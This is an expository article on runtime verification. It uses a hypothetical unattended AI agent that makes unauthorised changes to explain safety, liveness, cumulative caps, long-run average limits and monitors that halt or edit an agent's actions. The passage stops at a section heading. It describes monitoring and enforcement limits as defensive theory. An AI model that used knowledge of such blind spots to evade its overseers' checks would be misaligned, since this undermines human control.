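# Which Limits on Total, Average and Eventual Behaviour Can a Finite Record Refute?

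## Traces, prefixes and the safety-liveness distinction

In computer science, runtime verification means checking a running system against a written requirement by reading the record of what the system has done. The record is always finite, but the requirement may cover an unlimited future. It may say that something never happens, that something eventually happens, or that an average holds in the long run. A finite record can prove that a system has broken some of these requirements, but for others no record is ever long enough, even if the system is in fact breaking them. Computer scientists have had an exact account of this difference since 1985, based on the concepts of safety and liveness, which came from work on proving programs correct.

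### An unattended agent and its log

As an example, an AI agent looks after a company's servers unattended, with no fixed end date. At each step it adds one line to a log. The line contains a 1 if the agent made an unauthorised change at that step and a 0 if it did not. It also carries at most one mark, f if a fault is present or s if the agent has restored service, so there are six possible lines.

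The running total S_n is the sum of the costs of the first n steps. The company could impose a *cumulative cap* on the agent, under which S_n must never exceed a fixed number C. It could set a *long-run average limit*, under which the average cost per step, S_n/n, must satisfy lim sup S_n/n ≤ r for a fixed rate r. Or it could impose a *recovery requirement*, under which restoration must follow every fault at some later step, with no deadline.

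These three requirements differ in what an auditor can conclude from the log. Suppose C is 3 and line 1,000 brings the running total to 4. The agent has broken the cap, and since no cost is negative, no later step can bring the total back down. Now suppose that a fault appeared at line 200 and service is still out at line 1,000. The auditor cannot conclude that the agent has broken the recovery requirement, because service may return at line 1,001. The auditor cannot conclude that the agent has broken the average limit either, because a long enough run of clean steps pulls down any average.

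### Traces, prefixes and verdicts

A *trace* is an infinite sequence of a system's observed steps, which for the agent are log lines. A *prefix* is the finite initial part of a trace that an observer has seen so far. A *property* is the set of traces that meet a requirement. The cumulative cap, for example, is the set of all traces on which S_n never exceeds C. A prefix is *bad* for a property if every trace that extends it violates the requirement, and *good* if every such trace meets it.

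Boker, Henzinger and colleagues (2023), in *Safety and Liveness of Quantitative Properties and Automata*, explain the idea with a "ghost monitor", an imaginary device that reads a trace one step at a time and tracks which truth values are still possible. At the start, both "true" and "false" usually are. The verdict is *refuted* after a bad prefix, when only "false" remains, *confirmed* after a good prefix, when only "true" remains, and *undecided* while both remain. Havelund and Peled (2023), in *On monitoring linear temporal properties*, use the same three verdicts but write "established" for "confirmed".

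The two definite verdicts are final, since every continuation of a bad prefix is bad, and likewise for good prefixes. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026), in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, treat "undecided" as a placeholder for a missing answer, not as a third truth value. The whole trace either meets the requirement or does not, but the observer lacks the information to tell which. The verdicts on the parts of a requirement therefore do not always determine the verdict on the whole. Before the log begins, "a fault is present at some step" and "some step is free of faults" are both undecided. But the claim that at least one of them holds is already confirmed, because the first line must make one of them true.

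These definitions cover every continuation built from the six possible lines, including many that this agent would never produce, because they assume nothing about how the agent works. Assumptions about the agent can turn an undecided verdict into a definite one, but the verdict then depends on those assumptions being true.

We define everything by infinite traces, even though nobody will ever see one. Havelund and Peled observe that a monitored system often keeps running with no end point known in advance. Logics for finite traces exist, but Amjad and colleagues point out that they describe completed runs, whereas a log read while the system is working is part of a longer run. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, traces the inconclusive verdicts of monitors to this mismatch between finite observation and infinite behaviour. Runs that do end can be treated as infinite by repeating the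 final state for ever. The infinite object is also often simpler, as Lamport (2024) remarks of infinite sets of states in *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, noting that we teach children arithmetic with infinitely many integers because a finite number of them would be more complicated.

### Safety, liveness and their duals

The distinction goes back to Lamport's *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (1977), which deals with programs made of several processes that run at once. Lamport wrote that proving such a program correct requires proving two essentially different types of property. A safety property states that something will not happen, and a liveness property states that something must happen. Lamport took examples from single-process programs, where never stopping with a wrong output is a safety property and stopping is a liveness property.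 According to the retrospective, these two needed generalising because few multiprocess algorithms are supposed to stop at all. Lamport took the names from Petri nets, a graphical model of concurrent processes in which both words have other meanings.

"Something will not happen" is a slogan, not yet a definition. Lamport made safety rigorous in 1984. A year later Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, did the same for liveness and gave safety a slightly more general form. Write P for a property, w for a finite prefix and β for an infinite continuation. Then:

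- P is a *safety property* if every trace outside P has a prefix w such that wβ lies outside P for every β.
- P is a *liveness property* if for every w there is some β such that wβ lies in P.

So every trace that violates a safety property has a bad prefix, while a liveness property has no bad prefixes. Alpern and Schneider also point out that the "bad thing" a safety property forbids must happen at an identifiable step, but the "good thing" a liveness property requires need not. For example, when a process has to make progress infinitely often, the good thing is spread over the entire trace.

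Alpern and Schneider argued that no definition of liveness could be more permissive than this one. If some prefix had no continuation that satisfied the property, reaching that prefix would count as a bad thing, and the property would be in part a safety property. They also tried stricter definitions, such as "absolute liveness", under which a trace that meets the requirement must still meet it after any prefix is put in front. The recovery requirement fails that test because a trace with no faults and no restorations meets it, but putting one faulty line in front adds a fault that is never repaired. Requirements of this kind, in which one event must lead to another, seemed to Alpern and Schneider to be clear cases of liveness, so they dropped the stricter version. They did not claim to have proved their own definition correct, since "good thing" is not a well-defined concept.

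The 1977 slogan "something must happen" can also be read to mean that whenever a requirement holds, some finite prefix confirms it. Amjad and colleagues mention this interpretation, which van Glabbeek has used elsewhere. On this reading, the recovery requirement would not be a liveness property, because a new fault can always follow the latest restoration, so no finite prefix confirms it. Alpern and Schneider's definition is the right one for deciding what a log can refute.

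The rival reading does describe a useful class, the *guarantee properties* (also called co-safety properties), for which every satisfying trace has a good prefix. Guarantee properties are exactly the complements of safety properties. For example, the complement of the cap is "the running total exceeds C at some step", and the log line that refutes the cap confirms this complement. The complements of liveness properties are the *co-liveness properties*, which Havelund and Peled named "morbidity" properties. These have no good prefix, because every prefix has some continuation that violates them.

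Linear temporal logic, which Amir Pnueli introduced to computer science in 1977, provides a compact notation. The formula □p, "always p", holds at a step if p holds at that step and at every later one. The formula ◊p, "eventually p", holds if p holds at that step or at some later one. □◊p therefore means that p holds infinitely often, and ◊□p means that p holds at every step from some point on. Many texts, including the course slides of Tripakis (2019), *Formal Specification*, write G for □ and F for ◊. The recovery requirement is □(f → ◊s), where the arrow means "if … then". The operators involve no arithmetic, so the average limit has to be expressed with sums and limits. It can still be classified, because the definitions of safety and liveness apply to any set of traces, whether or not a formula describes it.

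With u for an unauthorised change and ¬ for "not", small examples of each class look like this:

| Requirement | Notation | Bad prefixes | Good prefixes | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unauthorised change ever happens | □¬u | any that contain a change | none | safety, co-liveness |
| The agent restores service at least once | ◊s | none | any that contain a restoration | guarantee, liveness |
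| The agent restores service infinitely often | □◊s | none | none | liveness, co-liveness |
| From some step on, no fault is present | ◊□¬f | none | none | liveness, co-liveness |
| The first line shows no fault | ¬f | any with a fault in line 1 | any with no fault in line 1 | safety, guarantee |

As the table shows, the classes overlap. The property ◊s is both a guarantee and a liveness property, but neither class contains the other, as *Monitorability of ω-regular languages* (2010) also notes. The last row is a guarantee property but not a liveness property, because a fault in line 1 refutes it. The requirement of infinitely many restorations is a liveness property but not a guarantee property. The only property that is both a safety and a liveness property is the set of all traces, which nothing can violate. An auditor will never get a verdict on the two rows with neither bad nor good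 prefixes. Other properties allow a verdict after some prefixes and rule it out after others, which is the subject of the theory of monitorability.

"Safety" is a technical term here, as are "good" and "bad" when applied to prefixes, and none of them refers to harm. If the agent takes a hospital's records offline and never brings them back, patients may die, but the requirement it has breached, □(f → ◊s), is a liveness property. Conversely, Alpern and Schneider list first-come-first-served among their safety properties, where the "bad thing" is only that somebody jumped the queue. *Model Checking of Safety Properties* (1999) gives an even simpler example, the property over the symbols 0 and 1 that contains just the two constant traces, all zeros and all ones. It is a safety property because any other trace must at some point switch from one symbol to the other, and the switch completes a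 bad prefix. "The agent makes an unauthorised change at some step" is a guarantee property, and its good prefixes are those that contain such a change.

### Traces as points in a space

Alpern and Schneider also described the distinction geometrically, following a suggestion from Gordon Plotkin. Two traces are close when they share a long prefix. If they agree on exactly the first ℓ steps, one can define their distance as 2^(−ℓ), so two logs that first differ at line 11 are 1/1,024 apart. The traces within a given distance of a trace t are then all the continuations of some prefix of t. Someone who has read a finite log knows only which of these neighbourhoods the trace lies in.

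A set is *closed* if it contains every trace that its members approach arbitrarily closely. The closed sets are the safety properties. If P is closed and t lies outside it, some neighbourhood of t contains no member of P, and the prefix that defines this neighbourhood is a bad prefix. The same steps in reverse show that every safety property is closed. A set is *dense* if every neighbourhood contains at least one of its members, which is also the definition of liveness. The guarantee properties are the *open* sets, the complements of the closed ones.

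The recovery requirement shows why a log cannot expose every violation when a set is not closed. Suppose a trace has a fault in line 1, a restoration in line 10 and no other marks. It still meets the requirement if the restoration moves to line 100, line 1,000 or any later line. As the restoration moves later, these traces converge to one with the fault and no restoration, which violates the requirement. No log can expose this violation, because every prefix of the violating trace is also a prefix of some trace that meets the requirement.

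### Splitting a property in two

Many requirements are neither safety nor liveness properties, but each is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Alpern and Schneider's proof uses the *safety closure* of a property P, written cl(P), which is the set of all traces that have no prefix bad for P. No trace in P has such a prefix, so cl(P) contains P. It is a safety property because any trace outside it has a prefix bad for P, and every continuation of that prefix is also outside it. It is also the strongest safety property that P implies. If Q is any safety property that contains P, then a trace outside Q has a prefix bad for Q. That prefix is also bad for P because Q contains P, so the trace is outside cl(P).

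Let L consist of the traces in P and all traces outside cl(P). The traces in both cl(P) and L are exactly those in P. To show that L is a liveness property, we must show that every prefix w has a continuation in L. If w is not bad for P, some continuation of w lies in P and therefore in L. If w is bad for P, all its continuations lie outside cl(P) and therefore in L. Hence P is the intersection of the safety property cl(P) and the liveness property L.

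Taking complements turns this into a second theorem, that every property is the union of a guarantee property and a co-liveness property. Amjad and colleagues prove that version first, derive the original from it, and have checked the whole argument in the proof assistant Isabelle.

P and cl(P) have the same bad prefixes, so the closure is all of P that a finite record can ever refute. The mere existence of a split would be much less informative, because another theorem in the 1985 paper shows that, given at least two possible log lines a and b, every property is the intersection of two *liveness* properties. One consists of the traces of P together with all traces that contain only a's from some point on, and the other is built the same way with b's. Both are liveness properties because any prefix can be continued with only a's or only b's, and only the traces of P belong to both. Even the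 cumulative cap is therefore the conjunction of two requirements that no log could refute individually. Plotkin disliked the definition of liveness because intersections do not preserve it. Splitting by the safety closure avoids this oddity because it puts all the bad prefixes in one part.

An example from Boker and colleagues illustrates the split. A system emits four kinds of observation: a request (rq), a grant (gr), a tick of the clock (tk) and anything else (oo). The requirement is that no second request come before a grant, and that a grant eventually follow every request. The safety closure depends on which prefixes are bad. A prefix is bad if it contains two requests with no grant between them. Any other prefix can continue with one grant and then oo forever, which meets the requirement, so no other prefix is bad. The safety closure is therefore the first half of the requirement,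 that no second request come before a grant.

The liveness part from the proof is a little weaker than the second half. It contains every trace in which a grant follows each request, and also every trace with a double request, such as rq rq tk tk tk …, where no grant ever comes. Combining either version with the closure gives back the original requirement, and the proof's version is the weakest that does so. A monitor that reads rq tk rq can report a refutation at the third observation, but after rq tk tk tk it must report "undecided" for as long as the clock ticks, even if the grant never comes.

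## Cumulative caps: how they are refuted and how they are enforced

The cumulative cap is the easiest of the company's three requirements to check, because the check needs only one number computed from the log. If the agent breaks the cap, the running total S_n exceeds C at some step n. Let w be the prefix that ends at that step. Every continuation of w has the same first n lines, so its running total also exceeds C at step n, which makes w a bad prefix. Every violating trace has such a prefix, so the cap is a safety property. Alpern and Schneider require the "bad thing" in a safety property to be irremediable, and passing C meets that condition because later lines cannot change S_n. Boker and colleagues use the unit-cost case in one of their proofs, noting that "at most n occurrences of the letter a" is safe.

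The proof needs C to be fixed in advance. If the company could raise C after the event, w would not refute the cap. The log must also record the costs, since the auditor has to compute S_n from the prefix.

The premise that costs are never negative has a different purpose. People often state a cap as a bound on the lifetime total, which is the limit of S_n as n grows, rather than as a bound on every S_n. When no cost is negative, S_n never falls, so the lifetime total is at most C exactly when no S_n exceeds C, and both wordings describe the same set of traces.

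The same premise lets an auditor work from a damaged log. Suppose the auditor can verify only some of the lines, and the costs on those lines add up to L. The other lines cannot lower the total, so S_n is at least L, and if L exceeds C, so does S_n. With C = 3, four verified changes refute the cap however many lines are missing. But a total of 2 in a damaged log does not show that the agent stayed within the cap, because the log may omit enough changes to put the agent far over it.

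No record can confirm the cap while further cost is possible. If S_n is at or below C, each of the next C + 1 lines could contain an unauthorised change, which would break the cap. The cap therefore has no good prefix and is a co-liveness property as well as a safety property. The ban on all unauthorised changes, □¬u, is the special case C = 0. An auditor can report that the agent has stayed within the cap so far and how much of the cap remains. To confirm the cap, the auditor would need to know that further cost is impossible, for example because the agent's access has been permanently removed.

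### Strict limits, offsets and unstated caps

A small change in a cap's wording can mean that no finite log refutes some violations. One example is the requirement "the lifetime total must be strictly below C", when costs can be arbitrarily small. A trace with costs C/2, C/4, C/8 and so on has a running total of C(1 − 2^(−n)) after n steps, which is always below C, but its lifetime total is exactly C, so it violates the requirement. The agent could stop incurring costs after any step and finish below C, so none of the trace's prefixes is bad and the strict limit is not a safety property.

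A strict cap, which requires the total to stay below C, becomes refutable by a finite record if there is a smallest unit of cost. Infinitely many costs of at least one unit would exceed any limit, so a trace with a finite total has a last costly step, where the running total reaches its final value. If the lifetime total is C or more, some finite prefix therefore already reaches C. With whole-number costs, for example, "strictly below 100" means "at most 99".

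A similar split appears when later terms count for less. Bansal, Chatterjee and Vardi (2021), in *On Satisficing in Quantitative Games*, study discounted totals of the form w_0 + w_1/d + w_2/d² + …, where d is greater than 1 and each w_k is a whole number between −μ and μ. They prove that, for any rational threshold v, "the total is at most v" is a safety property and "the total is strictly below v" is a guarantee (co-safety) property. *Automata-based Quantitative Verification* (2020) proves the same split for all rational discount factors.

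With discounting, the steps after the first n can change the total by at most μ/(d^(n−1)(d−1)), which shrinks towards zero as n grows. If the final total is above v, this bound eventually becomes smaller than the excess, and the prefix is then bad. If the final total is below v, the prefix eventually becomes good in the same way. Only a total of exactly v can stay undecided forever. Discounting therefore lets a finite log confirm some caps, which is impossible with undiscounted costs.

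Suppose the total allows offsets, so that a line counts −1 when the agent reverses an earlier unauthorised change. "The net running total never exceeds C" is still a safety property, since the proof above did not use the sign of the costs. But no log can refute "the net total ends at or below C". If C is 100 and the net total in the log is 104, four reversals would bring it back to 100. Any other prefix can also continue with enough reversals and then no further cost, so the requirement has no bad prefix. The argument from damaged logs also fails with offsets, because a missing line may contain one.

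A limit on future credits can make a cap on the final total refutable again. Bansal and colleagues give an exact test for the discounted setting. A prefix is bad for "the total is at most v" if and only if the total so far, minus the most that later credits can take off, exceeds v. Suppose that d = 2, μ = 10 and v = 12, and that the first three discounted costs are 10, 5 and 2.5. After two steps the total is 15, but later credits could take off as much as 5 and bring it down to 10, which is within the cap. After three steps the total is 17.5 and later credits can take off at most 2.5, so the final total will be at least 15 and the requirement is refuted.

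A weaker requirement sets no number and says only that the total must be finite. For unit costs, this means that the agent makes finitely many unauthorised changes, which is the property ◊□¬u. Any finite log can continue with no further unauthorised changes or with one on every line, so no log can refute or confirm the requirement, even if it contains a million changes. A trace that violates the requirement eventually exceeds every numbered cap, but the violation does not happen at any particular step. A company that raises the cap whenever the agent reaches it is in effect requiring only a finite total, and no log could show that the agent had violated that requirement.

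### Costs the agent has already committed

An agent can make a breach unavoidable before the running total passes C. Suppose C is 100, the total stands at 97, and the agent starts a batch job that nobody can cancel. The job will make five unauthorised changes over the next five steps, taking the total to 102.

The prefix that ends with the start of the job is bad only relative to the traces that the system can actually produce, because the job's changes never appear on some of the other continuations. Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), define safety relative to such a set, which they call a trace universe. If K_n is the least further cost of any continuation that the system can produce, the prefix is bad in this relative sense as soon as S_n + K_n exceeds C.

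The company could avoid relying on the claim that nobody can cancel the job by charging all five units to the line that starts it. The total would then reach 102 on that line, and the ordinary proof would apply. But if someone cancelled the job, the company would have to let the charge stand or enter a credit, and credits bring back the difficulty with final totals.

### What a lifetime cap means for the average

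A lifetime cap forces the long-run average cost to zero. If S_n never exceeds C, then S_n/n never exceeds C/n, which approaches zero as n grows. With unit costs, at most C lines of the trace contain a change, so an agent that runs forever must eventually stop making changes. If costs can be arbitrarily small, the agent may incur some cost at every step, as in the series C/2, C/4, C/8, but the costs must approach zero.

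A fixed cap on total unauthorised changes is a severe demand on a service with no end date. An agent that makes one unauthorised change per 10,000 steps on average will use up a cap of 100 in about a million steps. A lower error rate only postpones the breach, since any constant rate above zero eventually exhausts any fixed cap. A budget that the company renews each month would avoid this, but it is a different requirement.

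The converse does not hold. An agent that makes a change at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on has a running total of about √n after n steps. Its average per step falls toward zero, but its total eventually exceeds any cap.

### Halting the agent before a breach

A log can refute the cap only after the agent has exceeded it. Preventing the breach requires a monitor that can intervene. *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (Cassar, 2018) calls this runtime enforcement, in which the monitor sits between the system and its surroundings and counters incorrect behaviour before it takes effect.

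The simplest intervention is to stop the system. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider asked which policies a monitor can enforce if it can only observe a system's steps and terminate the system when the next step would violate the policy. Firewalls and operating-system security kernels are monitors of this kind. Because such a monitor has no information about future steps or other possible runs, it can enforce only policies that meet three conditions. Whether an execution is acceptable must depend on that execution alone. If the monitor rejects a finite execution, it must also reject every extension of it, because the system might stop before reaching an acceptable one. The monitor must reject any unacceptable execution after finitely many steps. Every policy that meets these conditions is a safety property, so halting monitors cannot exactly enforce any other kind of policy.

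For the cap, the monitor can be a counter that starts at 0 and rises by one with each unauthorised change. Once the count reaches C, the monitor halts the agent if it attempts another unauthorised change, before that change takes place. The counter needs only C + 1 states. Schneider points out that some safety properties need memory that grows without bound, such as the requirement that a variable always equal the sum of its earlier values. A fixed cap that counts each change as one avoids this problem because the monitor never has to count past C.

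Halting protects the cap because a stopped agent adds no cost. If the log repeats its final state for ever, as is usual for runs that end, the running total stays the same. But if a fault is present when the monitor halts the agent, the service never comes back and the trace violates the recovery requirement. Schneider's example from electronic commerce has the same structure. Its policy forbids the provider to do anything except deliver the service once a customer has paid. A provider that stops after taking the money complies with this policy. Customers actually want a policy that requires service to follow payment, but that is not a safety property.

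A halting monitor can enforce some other requirements indirectly, by enforcing a stronger safety property. A monitor that enforces a lifetime cap also guarantees the long-run average limit, since the cap forces the average to zero. As Schneider warns, the stronger policy may forbid executions that the original one allowed. The lifetime cap would forbid an agent from making changes at a steady rate below r, which the average limit permits. For recovery, one stronger safety property is that no fault ever occurs, but a monitor cannot enforce it because it cannot prevent faults such as disk failures.

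A monitor that can only halt the system cannot enforce some safety properties. Schneider gives the example of a rule that nobody may wait for a resource longer than a fixed number of seconds. A log can show that the rule was broken, but halting the system cannot prevent a violation because time keeps passing. If the rule counts execution steps instead of seconds, a monitor can enforce it, since no steps occur after a halt.

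Basin and colleagues distinguish actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as clock ticks and failures. In their account, a monitor can enforce a policy only if every violating trace has a bad prefix that ends in a preventable action. A ban on logins for three time units after a failure meets this condition, because the monitor can refuse the login. A requirement to deliver within three time units of a request fails it, because the violation occurs on a clock tick, which the monitor cannot prevent.

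The same test applies to caps. If each hour of outage adds one unit to the total, a cap on that total is a safety property, but halting the agent during an outage will not enforce the cap and may prolong the outage. The monitor cannot stop the batch job's five changes once the job is running, but it can enforce the cap by blocking the job from starting whenever S_n + 5 exceeds C.

### Suppressing and inserting actions

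Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), asked what more a monitor can do if it can edit the stream of actions. They require a monitor to be sound, meaning that the actions it lets out always obey the policy, and transparent, meaning that an execution that already obeys the policy passes through with its meaning intact. They first show that if valid executions must pass through unaltered, halting monitors enforce exactly those safety properties for which doing nothing complies and an algorithm can decide whether any given finite execution complies. The cap on unauthorised changes meets both conditions, since an idle agent has a total of zero and an algorithm can add up the total for any finite execution and compare it with the cap.

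A monitor that can suppress single actions enforces the cap with less disruption, because it can discard change number C + 1 and let the agent carry on with other work, including any repair that needs no unauthorised change. Cassar shows how to generate such monitors automatically from formulas in a restricted logic for safety properties, and proves them sound and transparent.

Editing also lets a monitor enforce some properties that are not safety properties. The monitor can hold back a series of actions while the program continues as if they had taken effect, then release them once the whole series is valid, much as databases treat unfinished transactions. Ligatti and colleagues prove that this method works for what they call *renewal properties*, subject to the same two conditions about idle runs and decidability. An infinite execution satisfies a renewal property if and only if infinitely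 many of its finite prefixes do. Every safety property is a renewal property, and so are some liveness properties, such as the rule that a program that does anything must eventually perform an audit.

The recovery requirement for a single service is also a renewal property, if a finite log counts as valid when no fault is outstanding. One restoration clears all earlier faults, so a trace meets the requirement exactly when infinitely many of its prefixes have no fault outstanding. An editing monitor can therefore enforce recovery in theory. The method fails in practice because the monitor would have to hold back each fault until the restoration arrives, and the fault has already happened by the time the monitor detects it.

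Ligatti and colleagues acknowledge such limits. A monitor cannot hold back an email while it waits to see what the program does with the reply, and it cannot insert an action that requires a secret key it does not have. Likewise, a monitor could insert a restoration only if it could repair the service itself.

The method fails even in theory when there are several services that fail independently. Ligatti and colleagues consider the rule that a program must eventually close every resource it opens. A program could open resource 1 and resource 2, close 1, open 3, close 2, open 4, and so on forever. It eventually closes every resource, but at least one is always open after the first step, so the execution does not have infinitely many valid prefixes. The recovery requirement falls outside the renewal class for the same reason when faults overlap in this way.

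### When cost reports arrive late

The monitors described so far add up costs as they occur. In practice, a cost may be known only later, for example when it takes a review to establish whether a change was authorised. Suppose the cap C is 100, each step costs 0 or 1, and reports arrive 20 steps late. The reported total R then leaves out the latest 20 steps, which may have cost up to 20, and the next step may cost 1 more. The total after the next step could therefore be as high as R + 21, so to guarantee the cap, the monitor must allow that step only if R is at most 79.

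At a reported total of 80, one more step could bring the true total to 101. A monitor that ignored the delay and allowed steps until the reported total reached 100 could let the true total reach 120. To prevent a breach, the monitor therefore needs an upper bound on the true total that includes the next step. A refutation remains valid despite the delay, because it needs only a lower bound on the cost so far, which the reported total provides. A reported total of 101 proves a breach, although the true total may by then be 121.

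If the latest 20 steps all had zero cost, the safety margin makes the monitor stop the agent at a true total of 80, which leaves a fifth of the cap unused. Pausing the agent wastes less of the cap than shutting it down, because the missing reports arrive during the pause. In general, if k steps are awaiting reports and no step can cost more than m, the monitor may allow the next step when R + m(k + 1) ≤ C. After a pause of 20 steps, k is zero, so an agent with a confirmed total of 80 can resume.

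If each step could cost up to 5, the agent would have to pause after its first 20 steps even with a clean record, because a 21st unreported step could bring the total to 105. If there is no upper limit on the cost of a step, no margin is large enough, and the monitor would have to establish each step's cost before allowing it.

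## Long-run averages and eventual recovery

Any constant error rate above zero eventually exceeds any fixed cap on the total, so a company that wants to keep an agent running for years may prefer to limit the rate of unauthorised changes instead. Suppose each step adds between 0 and 1 to a running total S_n, and the company permits a rate r, where 0 ≤ r < 1. After n steps the running average is S_n/n. This average may never settle on one value, so the long-run average limit is defined using the *limit superior*, or lim sup. For each step N, take the highest level that the running average reaches or approaches from step N onwards. Increasing N only removes steps from consideration, so this level never rises, and it converges. The lim sup is the value it converges to, and the long-run average limit requires that value to be at most r.

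No log can refute or confirm this limit. Take a log with n lines and a running total of S_n. If the next m lines each add 0 to the total, the running average becomes S_n/(n + m), which approaches zero as m grows, so any log followed by zeros for ever meets the limit. If the next m lines each add 1, the running average becomes (S_n + m)/(n + m), which approaches 1. Since r is below 1, any log followed by ones for ever breaks the limit. The limit therefore has neither bad nor good prefixes, which makes it both a liveness and a co-liveness property.

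Suppose that r is 0.1 and that an agent has averaged 0.5 over 10,000 steps, for a total of 5,000. After another 40,000 cost-free steps, its average is 5,000/50,000, or 0.1. In general, an agent above the limit needs S_n/r − n cost-free steps to bring its average down to r. Later steps can also raise a low average. An agent that has averaged 0.1 over 10,000 steps will average 9,000/18,000, or 0.5, after another 8,000 steps that cost 1 each.

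The first million steps of a trace have no effect on the lim sup of its running average. An auditor may still think the average has settled by then, because one more step moves it by less than a millionth. Bose, Ibsen-Jensen and colleagues (2024), in *The Power of Counting Steps in Quantitative Games*, call a property *prefix-independent* if putting a finite prefix in front of a trace never changes whether the trace has the property, and they note that limits on the long-run average are of this kind. Putting k steps in front adds at most k to the running total and exactly k to the length, and both changes become negligible once the trace is much longer than k.

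A finite record can neither confirm nor refute a prefix-independent property that some traces have and others lack. Suppose trace t has the property and trace t′ lacks it. Any prefix w can continue with t, which gives a trace that has the property, or with t′, which gives one that lacks it, so w is neither good nor bad. Prefix-independence also means that a log with an average of 0.9 over a million lines has the same compliant continuations as a log with no costs. An auditor can draw conclusions about the long-run average from either log only by assuming a link between past and future, as statistical estimates do.

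### Limit superior and limit inferior

The *limit inferior*, or lim inf, is the limit, as N grows, of the lowest level that the running average reaches or approaches from step N onwards. If the running average converges, the lim inf and the lim sup are equal. If it keeps swinging without settling, they differ, and a company that picks the wrong one may permit behaviour it meant to forbid.

Consider an agent whose costs come in alternating blocks of ones and zeros, with block lengths 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on.

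| Blocks completed | Last block | Steps | Running total | Running average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ones | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | zeros | 3 | 1 | 0.333 |
| 3 | ones | 7 | 5 | 0.714 |
| 4 | zeros | 15 | 5 | 0.333 |
| 5 | ones | 31 | 21 | 0.677 |
| 6 | zeros | 63 | 21 | 0.333 |
| 19 | ones | 524,287 | 349,525 | 0.667 |
| 20 | zeros | 1,048,575 | 349,525 | 0.333 |

After 2j blocks the log has 4^j − 1 lines, and exactly a third of them are ones. The next block adds 4^j ones, so the log then has (4^(j+1) − 1)/3 ones in 2·4^j − 1 lines, and this average approaches 2/3 as j grows. Within a block the average moves in only one direction, so its extremes lie at the ends of blocks. The lim inf is therefore 1/3 and the lim sup is 2/3. This agent meets a limit of r = 0.5 on the lim inf but breaks the same limit on the lim sup.

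Faster-growing blocks widen the gap. If block k is k times as long as all the earlier blocks together, the running average keeps returning to values ever closer to 0 and ever closer to 1. Such an agent satisfies a limit of zero on the lim inf, even though at infinitely many points almost every line of its log so far records an unauthorised change. The same limit on the lim sup excludes this behaviour.

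The two limits can differ only if good and bad phases keep getting longer. If the average is 2/3 at step n, bringing it down to 1/3 takes another n steps that add nothing to the total, so each phase has to last about as long as the whole log before it. If an agent settles into a repeating cycle of fixed length, its running average converges and the choice of limit makes no difference.

### Quantifiers and the levels of the hierarchy

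Written out with "for all" (∀) and "there is" (∃), the two requirements are:

- Recovery: ∀i ∃j > i such that, if line i shows a fault, line j shows a restoration.
- Average limit: ∀m ∃N ∀n ≥ N, S_n/n ≤ r + 1/m.

Under the average limit, for every tolerance 1/m, the running average must stay at or below r + 1/m from some step on. The tolerance cannot be left out. An agent that makes only one unauthorised change, at step 1, has a running average of 1/n after n steps. This is always above zero, but the long-run average is zero, so the agent meets the limit for r = 0.

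On sets of traces, "for all" corresponds to an intersection and "there is" to a union. Repeating these operations produces the *safety-progress hierarchy*. Boker and colleagues describe it as a Borel hierarchy, a standard topological ranking of sets by the number of rounds of countable unions and intersections needed to build them. The first level contains the safety properties (Π₁, the closed sets) and the guarantee properties (Σ₁, the open sets). The second contains the *response* properties (Π₂), which are countable intersections of guarantee properties, and the *persistence* properties (Σ₂), which are countable unions of safety properties. The third contains countable intersections of persistence properties (Π₃) and countable unions of response properties (Σ₃). Each level includes the ones below it.

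Recovery is a response property because it is the intersection, over all i, of the guarantee properties "line i shows no fault, or some later line shows a restoration". Defining the average limit takes a union as well as an intersection. For a fixed m and N, "from step N on, the running average never exceeds r + 1/m" is a safety property, because a log can refute it. The union of these properties over all N is a persistence property. The average limit is the intersection of those unions over all m, which puts it on the third level.

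| Requirement | Quantifiers | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative cap | ∀n: S_n ≤ C | Π₁, safety |
| Restored at least once | ∃j: line j shows a restoration | Σ₁, guarantee |
| Every fault eventually followed by restoration | ∀i ∃j > i: if i shows a fault, j shows a restoration | Π₂, response |
| Eventually fault-free for good | ∃N ∀n ≥ N: line n shows no fault | Σ₂, persistence |
| lim inf S_n/n ≤ r | ∀m ∀N ∃n ≥ N: S_n/n ≤ r + 1/m | Π₂, response |
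| lim sup S_n/n < r | ∃m ∃N ∀n ≥ N: S_n/n ≤ r − 1/m | Σ₂, persistence |
| lim sup S_n/n ≤ r | ∀m ∃N ∀n ≥ N: S_n/n ≤ r + 1/m | Π₃ |
| lim inf S_n/n < r | ∃m ∀N ∃n ≥ N: S_n/n ≤ r − 1/m | Σ₃ |

The strict limit on the lim sup is one level lower than the non-strict one, even though it is more demanding. This is because the strict version is a countable union of Σ₂ sets, which is itself in Σ₂ (*Positionality in Σ₀² and a completeness result*, 2023).

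A formula gives only an upper bound on a requirement's level, since a different formula might place it lower. No formula places the average limit lower. Suppose first that the limit were a countable intersection of guarantee properties G₁, G₂ and so on. Let the agent start with zeros. An endless run of zeros meets the limit and so belongs to G₁, which means that after finitely many zeros the prefix is good for G₁. Now let the agent incur a cost of 1 per step until its average exceeds (1 + r)/2, then return to zeros until the prefix is good for G₂, and so on. The resulting trace belongs to every G, so it should meet the limit. But its average exceeds (1 + r)/2, which is greater than r, infinitely often, so the trace breaks the limit.

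Suppose instead that the limit were a countable union of safety properties Q₁, Q₂ and so on. Let the agent run at a constant cost slightly above r. If it did so for ever, it would break the limit, so the trace would lie outside Q₁ and some prefix of it would be bad for Q₁. After that prefix, let the agent reduce its cost to a value closer to r, but still above it, until the prefix is also bad for Q₂. Repeat this for each later Q, with the costs approaching r. The resulting trace lies outside every Q, so it would have to break the limit. But its costs converge to r, so its average does too, and the trace meets the limit. The average limit is therefore in neither class of the second level.

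The same method shows that recovery is not a persistence property. If it were a union of safety properties, the agent could leave a fault in place until the prefix was bad for the first property, restore service, then do the same with a new fault for the second, and so on. The resulting trace satisfies recovery, because every fault is eventually followed by a restoration, but it lies outside the union.

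### What a higher level means for an observer

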